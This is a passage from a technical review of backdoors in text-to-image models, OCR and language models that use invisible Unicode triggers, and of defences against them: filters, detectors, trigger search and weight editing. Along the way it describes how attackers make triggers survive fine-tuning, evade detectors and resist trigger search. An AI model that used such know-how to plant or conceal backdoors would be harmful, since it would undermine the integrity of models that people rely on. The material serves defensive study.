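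| Style: oil painting | 8,000 | 64.9% | 13.16 |

The 2,000 training steps for a patch took under two hours on four data-centre graphics processors. A patch is probably the easiest payload to learn because the same pixels appear in the same place every time. Image classifiers determined whether each attack had succeeded. The object classifiers were only a little over 90% accurate, so the figures for objects are approximate.

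The object backdoor also responded to meaning. A triggered prompt for a "puppy" produced a kitten, although "puppy" was not in the training captions.

### Does the text encoder keep U+200B?

BadT2I trains the U-Net and leaves the text encoder unchanged. The encoder comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates text to images. U+200B must have reached the encoder in these experiments, because otherwise the U-Net would have received the same text encoding with or without the trigger.

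OpenAI's code for CLIP first runs the prompt through ftfy, a Python library that repairs garbled text. ftfy deletes the byte order mark and most of the older control codes but keeps U+200B. The code then merges runs of white space and converts the text to lower case, neither of which affects U+200B. CLIP's vocabulary is built from bytes, so it can represent the character.

If ftfy is not installed, Hugging Face's standard CLIP tokenizer from that period, which many Stable Diffusion programs use, falls back on BERT's cleaning step, which deletes U+200B. The same backdoored model could therefore respond to the trigger on a computer with ftfy but not on one without it. A tester without ftfy might wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

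*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes U+200B as a one-token trigger. BadT2I places it before the first word, followed by a space, so it doesn't split any word. Many evasion attacks work by damaging familiar words, but that can't explain BadT2I's results.

### Visible triggers and further training

U+200B seems to work about as well as a rare visible string, although Zhai and colleagues did not compare the two under identical conditions. The nearest comparison is between their separate models with U+200B and a single model with three backdoors, triggered by the strings "alz", "zshq" and "sks". The success rates with U+200B and with the visible strings were 97.8% and 98.1% for the landscape patch, 65.8% and 61.8% for replacing a dog with a cat, and 75.7% and 72.9% for black-and-white photos.

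Ordinary words were harder to use as triggers. With "I love diffusion" as the trigger, the patch also appeared when a prompt contained only some of those words. The researchers solved this in the clean half of the training, where they added part of the phrase to some prompts, put the whole phrase in the wrong place in others, and trained the model to draw normal pictures for both. An attacker could probably use the same method to make a model ignore a stray U+200B in the middle of a prompt and respond only to one at the start.

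The patch backdoor also survived ordinary fine-tuning. After 10,000 further steps on clean data, the model still reproduced the patch closely, with a mean squared error of 0.068. Souly and colleagues likewise found that clean examples do little to weaken a backdoor. Fine-tuning did weaken the backdoor when the researchers put the trigger in some of the new prompts and paired those prompts with normal pictures. The backdoor soon disappeared when the trigger was at the start, where the model had learned it, and weakened gradually when the trigger was in random positions.

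This kind of repair requires knowing the trigger. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025), a later repair method tested on BadT2I, also assumes that the defender knows at least part of the trigger phrase.

### Detectors that watch the model

A list of a prompt's characters would reveal U+200B but not a visible trigger. Most research on image generators has instead looked for signs of a backdoor in the model's behaviour. Two scores describe these detectors:

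- **F1** combines precision *P* (the share of flagged prompts that really contain the trigger) and recall *R* (the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags): $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.
- **AUC** is the chance that a random triggered prompt looks more suspicious to the detector than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%.

F1 can mislead. If half the test prompts contain the trigger, a detector that flags every prompt has an F1 of 66.7%.

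*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) detects triggered prompts using attention maps, which show the parts of the picture that each token influences. The researchers found that a trigger makes the other tokens' maps resemble its own. One detector flags a prompt if its maps differ too little from their average. The other measures how the maps vary together and compares the result with those from known clean and triggered prompts. The detectors had average F1 scores of 86.5% and 88.9% on two other attacks, which used look-alike letters and visible words as triggers.

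A year later, the same researchers tested both detectors on BadT2I in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which also introduced a method that follows the attention maps over time. While the model generates a triggered image, attention to the token that marks the end of the prompt tends to change unusually slowly. One version treats each map separately, and the other also models how the maps affect one another. The tests used object-swap payloads, with U+200B placed directly before the object's name.

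| Detector | F1 on BadT2I | AUC on BadT2I |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, difference from the average | 22.2% | 59.9% |
| T2IShield, joint variation | 0% | 50.3% |
| UFID | 5.2% | 70.1% |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis, separate maps | 50.0% | 60.4% |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis, interacting maps | 60.5% | 61.3% |

None of these results is good. The best F1 is lower than a detector would get by flagging every prompt, although the method that achieved it averaged 79.5% over five attacks. UFID, an older method, has the best AUC. It generates pictures from altered versions of a prompt and flags the prompt if the pictures are too similar. Its low F1 shows that the chosen threshold caught very few triggered prompts.

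Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, report much better detection, with U+200B at the start of the prompt. Their method needs only the prompt and the pictures:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists those in the picture.
2. The program notes any mismatch, such as a cat that nobody asked for.
3. It removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt and generates five new pictures.
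4. If the mismatch persists, it flags the prompt.

The program checks for patches and unexpected styles in a similar way. The third step works only if the edited prompt still contains the trigger, so a program that dropped U+200B when rewriting the prompt would make the backdoor undetectable. The table gives the results on BadT2I.

| Detector | F1, object | F1, patch | F1, style | Clean prompts flagged |
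|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 44.0% | 22.2% | 5.9% | 27–36% |
| UFID | 66.7% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 52–60% |
| NaviT2I | 87.0% | 92.9% | 88.4% | 4–6% |
| BlackMirror | 87.0% | 90.6% | 85.7% | 14–28% |

UFID's F1 for object swaps is 66.7% here and 5.2% in the earlier table. The difference is probably due in large part to the threshold. UFID flagged more than half of the clean prompts in this test.

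BlackMirror's false alarms would also be a problem for a public service, where nearly all prompts are clean. The paper's text gives a false-alarm rate below 5% for object swaps, but its table gives 14.3% for BadT2I. Even the 14.3% is a rough estimate, because BlackMirror's percentages on BadT2I are all consistent with a test of 50 prompts, not the 200 per attack that the paper describes. The 14.3% could come from four false alarms in 28 clean prompts, which would be compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 31%.

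Detection also depends on the payload. When the backdoor turned motorbikes into bicycles, BlackMirror caught only 52% of triggered prompts and its F1 fell to 60.5%. The word "bike" can mean either vehicle, which may have caused errors in the models that compare the prompt with the picture.

NaviT2I flagged far fewer clean prompts, but it needs access to the model's internals. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* that NaviT2I hides one token at a time, measures how much the model's early activity changes, and adjusts for the change in meaning. This should suit invisible triggers, since removing a trigger such as a zero width space changes the picture a lot but barely changes the prompt's meaning.

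*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* introduces another detector, which strengthens or weakens the prompt's influence and measures how the model responds. The detector improved AUC by an average of 9.1% over the best earlier method, but an average over several attacks reveals little about how well it detects BadT2I. The newer detector in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* trains only on clean prompts, learning how a picture normally develops from step to step and flagging departures from that pattern. The paper tests it on BadT2I with two triggers, U+200B and the visible sentence "I like this photo." Results for the visible sentence would not show how well the detector finds an invisible character.

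### A text recognizer that adds invisible characters

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of text into stored characters. In *Invisible Threats*, Conti, Farronato and colleagues (2023) backdoored an OCR program so that a small visible patch in the picture (the trigger) makes it add an invisible character (the payload) to the transcript. The character is meant to disrupt the language system that reads the transcript next, as in Pajola and Conti's Zero-Width attack.

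The researchers trained Calamari, an open OCR program, on 5,000 lines of Shakespeare set in more than 100 fonts. In the poisoned pictures, they placed a small grey or coloured patch on top of a letter "a" or just to its right. The matching transcript had the correct letter followed by a zero-width character. They trained 60 models, three for each combination of four patch designs and five poisoning rates (0%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%).

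The paper reports a success rate of about 90% at high poisoning rates, but it defines success in an unusual way:

$$\text{reported success} = \frac{R + (100 - E)}{2}$$

*R* is the percentage of patches that produce the invisible character. *E* is the character error rate on the poisoned pictures, measured after deleting any invisible characters. An unpoisoned model never produces the invisible character but reads the letters well, so it scores about 50%. If a model reads every letter correctly, a score of 90% means that *R* is 80%. The abstract's statement that the attack works on around 90% of poisoned pictures would be right only if the model also misread about 10% of the characters. The conclusion also gives results for poisoning rates of 40% and 60%. The researchers did not test these rates and may have read the results off a graph.

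Patches worked better beside the letter than on top of it. Italic fonts were more vulnerable than bold ones, perhaps because thick strokes interfere with the patch.

On clean pages, the character error rate stayed below 20% for every model and rose slightly with the poisoning rate. However, the backdoor could activate by accident without raising this rate much. The letter "a" makes up roughly 6% of the characters in English text, counting spaces, so a model that added an invisible character after every ordinary "a" would raise its error rate by only about 6 points while contaminating nearly every sentence. The risk of accidental activation is greatest at a 100% poisoning rate, where the model never trains on a clean picture. The paper doesn't report these extra characters separately from misread letters.

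Conti and colleagues did not feed the transcripts into a language system, relying instead on the earlier evasion results, which came from carefully placed characters. They always placed their own patches at an "a", so the attack as tested could alter "hate" but not "kill". Any effect on a language system would also depend on whether its tokenizer keeps the invisible character.

The OCR attack can still evade a filter that checks for invisible characters at upload, because a scanned page has no code points. The characters first appear in the OCR program's output, so any filter has to run after that step. If the language system had its own backdoor, the added character could trigger it, although no published experiment seems to have combined the two attacks.

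Boucher and colleagues proposed OCR as a defence against invisible characters. This backdoor does not necessarily defeat that defence, because the defender draws the picture from stored text and an attacker has no obvious way to add a patch. Scans and photographs from outside are more dangerous because the attacker can control their pixels.

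## Finding and removing invisible triggers

The easiest defence against an invisible trigger is to delete invisible characters before the text reaches the model. The defender doesn't need to know which character the attacker chose, or even whether the model has a backdoor. But some languages need invisible characters, so the defender has to decide which ones to keep. Finding an unknown trigger in a finished model is much harder, and researchers have tested the newest methods almost entirely on visible triggers.

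### Filtering by Unicode property

A simple filter has four steps:

1. In text from web pages, turn escapes such as `&#8203;` back into characters.
2. Delete every code point that has the Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property.
3. Delete control codes other than tab, line feed and carriage return.
4. Normalize what remains.

Normalization is not enough by itself. Suppose someone writes "fine" with the single character "ﬁ" (U+FB01), then adds a zero width space (U+200B) after it and a variation selector (U+FE0F) at the end:

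| Stage | Code points |
|---|---|
| Original | U+FB01 U+200B U+006E U+0065 U+FE0F |
| After NFKC alone | U+0066 U+0069 U+200B U+006E U+0065 U+FE0F |
| After all four steps, with NFKC as the last | U+0066 U+0069 U+006E U+0065 |

NFKC replaces "ﬁ" with two ordinary letters but keeps both invisible characters.

Normalization is still useful as the last step, because some characters that could serve as triggers, such as unusual spaces, are not default-ignorable. Nemecek and colleagues recount how, in April 2025, an education company found narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in long answers from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. People took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. NFKC turns these spaces into ordinary ones, but it also turns 10⁵ into 105, so the developer of a general-purpose model may prefer NFC and a separate rule for spaces.

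The filter should delete invisible characters before it normalizes the text. If a joiner stands between an "e" and a combining accent, normalizing first leaves the letter and accent as separate characters even after the filter deletes the joiner, and a model could learn that unusual sequence as a trigger.

Private-use characters get past all four steps. Unicode leaves these code points for anyone to define, and software typically draws them as blanks if no font defines them, according to MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques. The entry cites GlassWorm, malware that used them to hide its code from people reading it in an editor. A strict filter should delete them too, unless the text depends on a font that defines them.

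A defender can also flag suspicious text for a person to check. MITRE suggests looking for files that have an unusually high density of invisible characters and also behave suspiciously when run. High density is a good sign of a hidden program, which needs many characters, but it can miss a trigger, which may be one character in a long review. In labelled training data, a better sign is an invisible character that appears in examples with nearly all the same label.

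### Skeletons

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes a procedure for checking whether two strings look alike. It reduces each string to a "skeleton":

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete all default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with a standard one that represents its look-alikes.
4. Convert to NFD again.

Two strings count as confusable if they have the same skeleton, though text that runs from right to left needs some extra steps first. Plain "ideas" and "ideas" with a zero width space have the same skeleton, so they count as confusable.

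Nemecek and colleagues say that the standard procedure deletes invisible characters. They left out this step in a version labeled "skeleton, keep ignorables" to measure the effect on look-alike letters separately. The full procedure, combined with compatibility normalization and a rule for spaces, erased their watermark in all 40 language varieties.

Skeletons are good for finding altered words but not for cleaning text. For example, the third step turns the digit 1 into a lower-case "l". The Consortium also warns that skeletons are not meant for display and can change between versions of Unicode. A defender could group the words of a training set by skeleton and inspect the groups with more than one spelling. Control codes would still need a separate check.

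### Filtering in training and in use

A filter can run on the training data, the finished model's input, both or neither. The table covers the case where the attacker only contributes poisoned data and the filter always deletes the trigger.

| Filter on training data | Filter on input | Does the model learn the backdoor? | Does the payload appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no, if every input goes through the filter |
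| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | no |

Filtering invisible characters from only the training data prevents the model from learning to link them to a payload. The characters can still reach the trained model in its input and split familiar words, so this filter does not stop evasion attacks or hidden messages.

Filtering only the input leaves a working backdoor in the weights, so the filter has to cover everything the model reads, including documents it retrieves, output from other programs and text from scanned pages. If someone copies the model and runs it without the filter, the backdoor works again. Still, input filtering is the only one of these options available to someone who downloads a model that an attacker trained.

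Filtering both the training data and the model's input protects against backdoors and most evasion attacks that use invisible characters. It also keeps the two consistent. A model trained on ordinary Persian, for example, may do worse if a filter strips the zero-width non-joiners from its input.

Khilar tested input filtering on six backdoors with visible triggers by deleting one token of each trigger from the prompts. The average attack success rate fell from 100% to 5%, and clean accuracy stayed at 88%. The filter did worst on "Violet ledger:", where the backdoor still worked 23% of the time after "ledger" was deleted, perhaps because "Violet" remained. A property filter should do better on an invisible trigger because it deletes the whole trigger.

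Deleting the trigger from the training data doesn't correct a poisoned example's label. In the earlier example of 10,000 film reviews, 300 negative reviews would still be marked "positive". The defender can remove them by discarding every example that contains a suspicious character. This would remove few other reviews from an English dataset, but it could remove most of a Persian one.

A training filter also has to cover almost all the data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a visible trigger, even in a very large training set. If an attacker adds 30,000 poisoned documents and the filter skips 1% of them because they are in an unusual file format, 300 stay in the training set.

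### Persian, Indic scripts and emoji

Deleting every default-ignorable character damages ordinary text. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) and "names of" without it. Deleting the zero-width joiner (U+200D) breaks up the shape of "Sri" in the Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" and splits a family emoji into separate people.

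A more careful filter keeps a joiner or non-joiner only where the script calls for it. The Consortium has written rules of this kind for identifiers, such as website names and the names of variables in programs:

| Rule | Character | Where the rule allows it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | non-joiner | between two letters that would otherwise connect | the Persian word for "a letter" |
| A2 | non-joiner | between two letters, after a virama (the sign that removes a vowel) | the Malayalam word for "eyewitness" |
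| B | joiner | after a letter and a virama, if no dependent vowel sign follows | "Sri" in Sinhala |

A non-joiner in the middle of "ideas" fails A1 because English letters don't connect in the way that rule requires, and it fails A2 because English has no virama. The filter deletes it but keeps the non-joiners that Persian spelling requires.

These rules also suit a filter against triggers because they allow an invisible character mostly where it changes how the text looks. If an attacker moves the trigger to one of those places, a reader of the language may notice that a word looks wrong. Tamil is an exception because it uses one of these characters in only one sequence, and most of the other sequences that the rules allow look the same with or without the character. The Consortium suggests allowing only the sequence that Tamil uses.

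The Unicode Consortium has removed the corresponding clause from UAX #31, its general standard for identifiers, and keeps the checks in the security standard. It has also made rule A1 stricter. The previous version allowed certain marks, such as vowel signs, between the non-joiner and the next letter, which gave an attacker another place to put the non-joiner.

*The Unicode Code Points and Internationalized Domain Names for Applications (IDNA)* (Faltstrom, 2010), also known as RFC 5892, sets rules for domain names that are looser than the Consortium's. According to the wording in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2012), a non-joiner may follow any virama, whether or not another letter comes next. Any text that passes the Consortium's current rules also passes the domain-name rules for joiners, so a filter needs only the Consortium's rules.

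A filter for ordinary text needs more exceptions than a filter for identifiers. The Consortium's rules cover modern everyday spelling, not teaching materials. For example, a textbook may put a joiner after a single Arabic letter to show its connected form, and the filter would delete that joiner because no virama comes before it. The rules also don't cover emoji, which a filter can check against the published list of sequences, keeping a joiner only inside a listed sequence and tag characters only in the flags of England, Scotland and Wales.

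The zero width space is harder to handle. Khmer and Thai text needs it, and readers often can't see whether it is in the right place. A filter could allow it only between letters of scripts that use it, but an attacker could then hide a trigger in Khmer text. Deleting it everywhere would leave the letters intact but remove information about where words end.

### Limits on variation selectors

The Unicode Consortium's profile for email addresses allows no more than four nonspacing marks in a row in the display name, and no mark may directly follow an identical one. Variation selectors count as nonspacing marks, so these limits prevent anyone from hiding a file there as one long string of selectors.

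The limit is much less effective against triggers, because an attacker could still put four different selectors after a letter, and the two main blocks allow over 4 billion ordered sequences of four. A stricter filter would keep at most one selector after a character, and only if Unicode lists that combination. It would delete a selector after the "e" in "ideas" but keep the one that makes a heart symbol appear in colour.

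Some invisible selectors would pass even this test, such as the two that leave the Chinese character for "mackerel" in its default form. The filter could also delete selectors that don't change the form, but this would require data on which selectors those are and which form the reader's font draws by default.

### Reading the picture

A defender can also remove invisible characters by rendering the text as an image and using OCR to convert the image back into text. A zero-width space leaves no mark in the image, so a normal OCR program cannot reproduce it. Unlike a property filter, OCR also tends to replace a look-alike letter, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word, with the ordinary letter.

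The main drawback of using OCR to remove invisible characters is that it misreads some visible ones. A program that reads 99.5% of characters correctly would make about 10 errors on a page of 2,000 characters. Errors in names, code and numbers are hard to correct because the surrounding words often don't reveal them. The program would also have to recognize the zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character used in Persian spelling, from a small gap between letters.

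The result also depends on the software that draws the image. If it displays a control code as a box, the OCR program may turn the box into another character. If a zero width space lets "ideas" break across two lines, the program may read "ide" and "as" as separate words. An attacker's trigger could then survive as a consistent OCR error.

Some language models read images of text directly, without tokens or OCR. A character that doesn't change the image can't trigger a backdoor in such a model, but an attacker can use a visible signal instead, such as a small patch or a slightly wider gap. This defence also doesn't protect existing models that read tokens. No published experiment seems to have tested it against a backdoor with an invisible trigger.

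### Paraphrasing and translation

Rewording a text is an effective way to remove invisible characters. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, none of the invisible marks remained after paraphrasing, or after translation into another language and back. Since none remained in 2,000 documents, the true rate at which marks remain is probably below about 0.15%.

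DIPPER, the paraphrasing model in the test, probably couldn't have copied even a one-character trigger, let alone the long sequences used as marks. It is based on T5, whose tokenizer seems unable to tell most invisible characters apart. A paraphrasing model with a byte-based tokenizer could copy these characters, as chatbots did when the researchers asked them to repeat text exactly.

Milder edits remove invisible marks less reliably. Swapping neighbouring words with a probability of 10% left 99.7% of the marks detectable. Marks made of look-alike letters were much more fragile. Swapping words left only 1.2% of them detectable, and changing the text to lower case removed them all.

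Paraphrasing an entire training set with another language model would take a lot of computing power and reduce the quality of the data. Paraphrasing is also unsuitable for contracts, code and poems, where the exact wording matters. A property filter removes the invisible characters with very little computation, so paraphrasing is mainly worth considering when the trigger might be a visible word or phrase.

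### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, where the model gave token *i* the probability $p_i$, it is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

ONION, a well-known filter for backdoor triggers, uses GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of a sentence with and without each word. If removing a word lowers the perplexity by more than a set threshold, the filter deletes that word. ONION was designed to catch rare words and odd letter strings, but it can also catch some invisible triggers because GPT-2's tokenizer keeps the invisible characters.

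Suppose a sentence has nine ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, and the altered word "ideas" adds four tokens with a probability of 0.001 each. Removing the altered word lowers the perplexity from about 41 to 10, so the word stands out. In a text with 1,000 ordinary tokens, removing the same word only lowers the perplexity from 10.2 to 10, so the filter has to work on short passages.

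ONION would delete the whole word "ideas", not just the invisible character inside it. It also has to run GPT-2 once for every word. If the scoring model's tokenizer discards the invisible character, as BERT's does, the altered word gets the same score as the plain one.

Perplexity has one advantage over a fixed list of characters: it takes the surrounding text into account. To a model trained on a lot of Persian, a non-joiner is probable after the prefix *mi-* but not in the middle of an English word. But a model trained on little Khmer may assign high perplexity even to ordinary Khmer. For text in languages that don't need invisible characters, deleting them is simpler and more reliable.

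### Guessing the trigger

A defender who strictly filters the input to a finished model doesn't need to find an invisible trigger. Searching for one is useful if the filter has to allow some invisible characters, or if the defender wants to know whether to trust the model's supplier.

The most direct way to find an invisible trigger is to insert each possible one into test inputs and compare the model's answers with its answers to the clean inputs. With a classifier, the tester looks for a character that causes many different inputs to get the same label. With a chatbot, the triggered behavior may be harder to recognize, since it could be a single false statement in an otherwise normal answer.

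The table assumes nine tests per candidate (three positions in each of three inputs) and a computer that runs 100 tests a second. The 130 characters are those that passed the display test in the provenance study, and 400 is roughly the total number of invisible characters.

| Possible trigger | Number of candidates | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One of 130 characters | 130 | 12 seconds |
| Ordered group of two | 16,900 | 25 minutes |
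| Ordered group of three | about 2.2 million | 2.3 days |
| Ordered group of four | about 286 million | 10 months |
| One of 400 characters | 400 | 36 seconds |
| Ordered group of four from 400 | 25.6 billion | 73 years |

Testing three inputs per position is usually enough to detect a strong backdoor. In Chen and colleagues' weakest result with one edit, the payload appeared on 71.8% of triggered inputs. If the inputs succeed or fail independently, the chance that none of the three produces the payload is $0.282^3$, or about 2%. But the tester also has to choose the right positions, because a model trained to respond to a character inside the last word may not respond to it between two other words.

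The search would be much shorter if part of a trigger produced part of the effect. The tester could find the best first character, keep it, and then search for the second. Finding a group of four characters would then require testing only 520 candidates (4 × 130).

The evidence on whether a step-by-step search would work is mixed. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TOKENSCANNER*, found that fragments of a trigger often activated backdoors in image generators, but in Khilar's language models, deleting a single token usually disabled the backdoor. Khilar had trained those models to answer honestly when a prompt contained a phrase that shared only part of the trigger, such as "Quartz tally:" instead of "Quartz ledger:". An attacker can do the same to prevent a step-by-step search.

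Other methods use the model's internal calculations to guide the search. According to Khilar, these methods found only about 16% of the triggers in a public competition, no better than a simple method based on random sentences. A newer method searches for inputs that attract unusual amounts of attention inside the model. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

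Khilar's own method looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. It needs the suspect's weights, the base model it came from, and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of that base model. One of these serves as the reference. The method works as follows:

1. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's.
2. Run the base model on each token in the vocabulary, after five short sentence openings, and record how the early layers represent the token.
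3. Calculate how strongly the difference in weights acts on each representation.
4. Compare each result with the same measurement for the clean models.
5. Report the token with the highest score, ignoring any that contain anything but letters or have fewer than three characters.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big\|\Delta W_{l,j}\,x_l[k]\big\|, \qquad z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

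Here $x_l[k]$ is the representation of token *k* at layer *l*, and $\Delta W_{l,j}$ is the difference in one of the *m* weight matrices that take it as input. The mean $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$ come from the clean models. Comparison with these models is necessary because ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model processes some tokens much more than others. On three backdoors, the method identified a trigger token every time with the comparison and never without it.

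Khilar finalized the method before testing it on 14 new backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14. An attacker who knew the formula could defeat the method by adding a penalty for high scores to the training loss. When Khilar tested this, the method no longer identified the trigger, and the backdoor still worked every time.

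All of Khilar's triggers were visible phrases. The published method could not report an invisible one, because its last step discards tokens that aren't made of letters, and a byte-based tokenizer turns a zero width space into such tokens. Removing that step would not be a good fix, because punctuation and word fragments dominate the top of the unfiltered ranking.

A deeper problem is that the method scores each token separately, while a trigger may span several. In "Quartz ledger:", it can detect "ledger" because the word is distinctive. The bytes of a zero width space, E2 80 8B, are much less distinctive, since curly quotation marks and long dashes share the first two. A backdoored model may respond strongly to the three bytes together but hardly at all to any one of them.

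A defender could probably adapt the method to score whole characters. For each of the roughly 400 invisible characters, the defender would give the base model all of the character's bytes and record the representation at the last byte. With five sentence openings, this would take about 2,000 runs of the base model, compared with about 246,000 for SmolLM2's full vocabulary. The defender would then compare the scores with those from clean models as before. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it might still miss a trigger made of several characters.

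It is also unclear whether Khilar's results hold for larger models and smaller shares of poisoned data. Khilar's main tests used models with fewer than 500 million weights, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in much larger models with a far smaller share of poisoned data.

### Scanning the vocabulary of an image generator

Liu and Zhang apply a similar idea to LoRAs, small sets of added weights that people share to customize image generators. Their program, TokenScanner, puts every token in the vocabulary into four simple prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the token. It measures how strongly the LoRA responds to each one, without generating any pictures. A scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds, not counting loading the model.

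To decide whether a LoRA is suspicious, TokenScanner looks at whether a few tokens have much higher scores than the rest. For the part of the model that draws the picture, it calculates:

$$A = \frac{\text{sum of the } a \text{ highest scores}}{\text{sum of the } 4a \text{ highest scores}}$$

The default for *a* is 5. A high *A* means the response is concentrated on a few tokens. The program uses a different score for changes to the text encoder, and compares both scores with those of 200 harmless LoRAs.

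Liu and Zhang tested TokenScanner on 840 backdoored LoRAs and 840 harmless ones. It caught 96.6% of the backdoored LoRAs and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if one public LoRA in 100 had a backdoor, only about 8% of the flagged LoRAs would have one. The program is more useful for suggesting triggers to test, since one of its top five suggestions was part of the trigger in 99.4% of the backdoored LoRAs.

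The triggers in this test included ordinary words and look-alike letters, but the paper doesn't mention any invisible characters. Liu and Zhang also adapted their scores to check individual prompts and tested this version on BadT2I's patch backdoor. It caught all 500 triggered prompts and flagged 2.8% of the clean ones. Zhai and colleagues originally used U+200B as the trigger for that backdoor, so the method may have caught an invisible character, but Liu and Zhang don't state which trigger they used. Checking a prompt that contains the trigger is also easier than finding the trigger from the weights alone.

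A vocabulary scan should find U+200B if the tokenizer gives it its own token, as CLIP's appears to. The scan is less certain to find characters that take several tokens. Liu and Zhang count a result as correct if the program finds any token in a trigger. This works for a phrase, where one word can reveal the rest, but a single byte could belong to hundreds of characters.

The program detected fewer of the backdoors in their test of the visible trigger "pass=9071", because no part of that trigger is distinctive. High scores spread to more than 900 other tokens instead of concentrating on a few. Raising *a* from 5 to 1,000 solved the problem in that test, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure which value to use. Invisible characters that share most of their bytes could cause the same problem.

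### Removing the backdoor from the weights

Even after a defender finds the trigger, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data is unlikely to disable it. When Khilar fine-tuned 17 backdoored models for one more pass through clean data, the average attack success rate fell only from 100% to 99%.

Khilar had more success editing the weights so that the early layers no longer responded to the trigger's highest-scoring token. The average attack success rate fell to 14%, and the edit met all of Khilar's criteria for a successful repair in 14 of the 17 models. But removing the response to the token "Zen", whose representation is similar to those of ordinary tokens, left the backdoor working and damaged the model's normal answers.

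Some invisible characters share the bytes E2 and 80 with curly quotation marks and dashes, so editing the model's weights to target those bytes might affect how it reads that punctuation while leaving the backdoor intact. An input filter avoids this risk because it removes the whole character and leaves the weights alone, but anyone who copies the model has to install the filter too.
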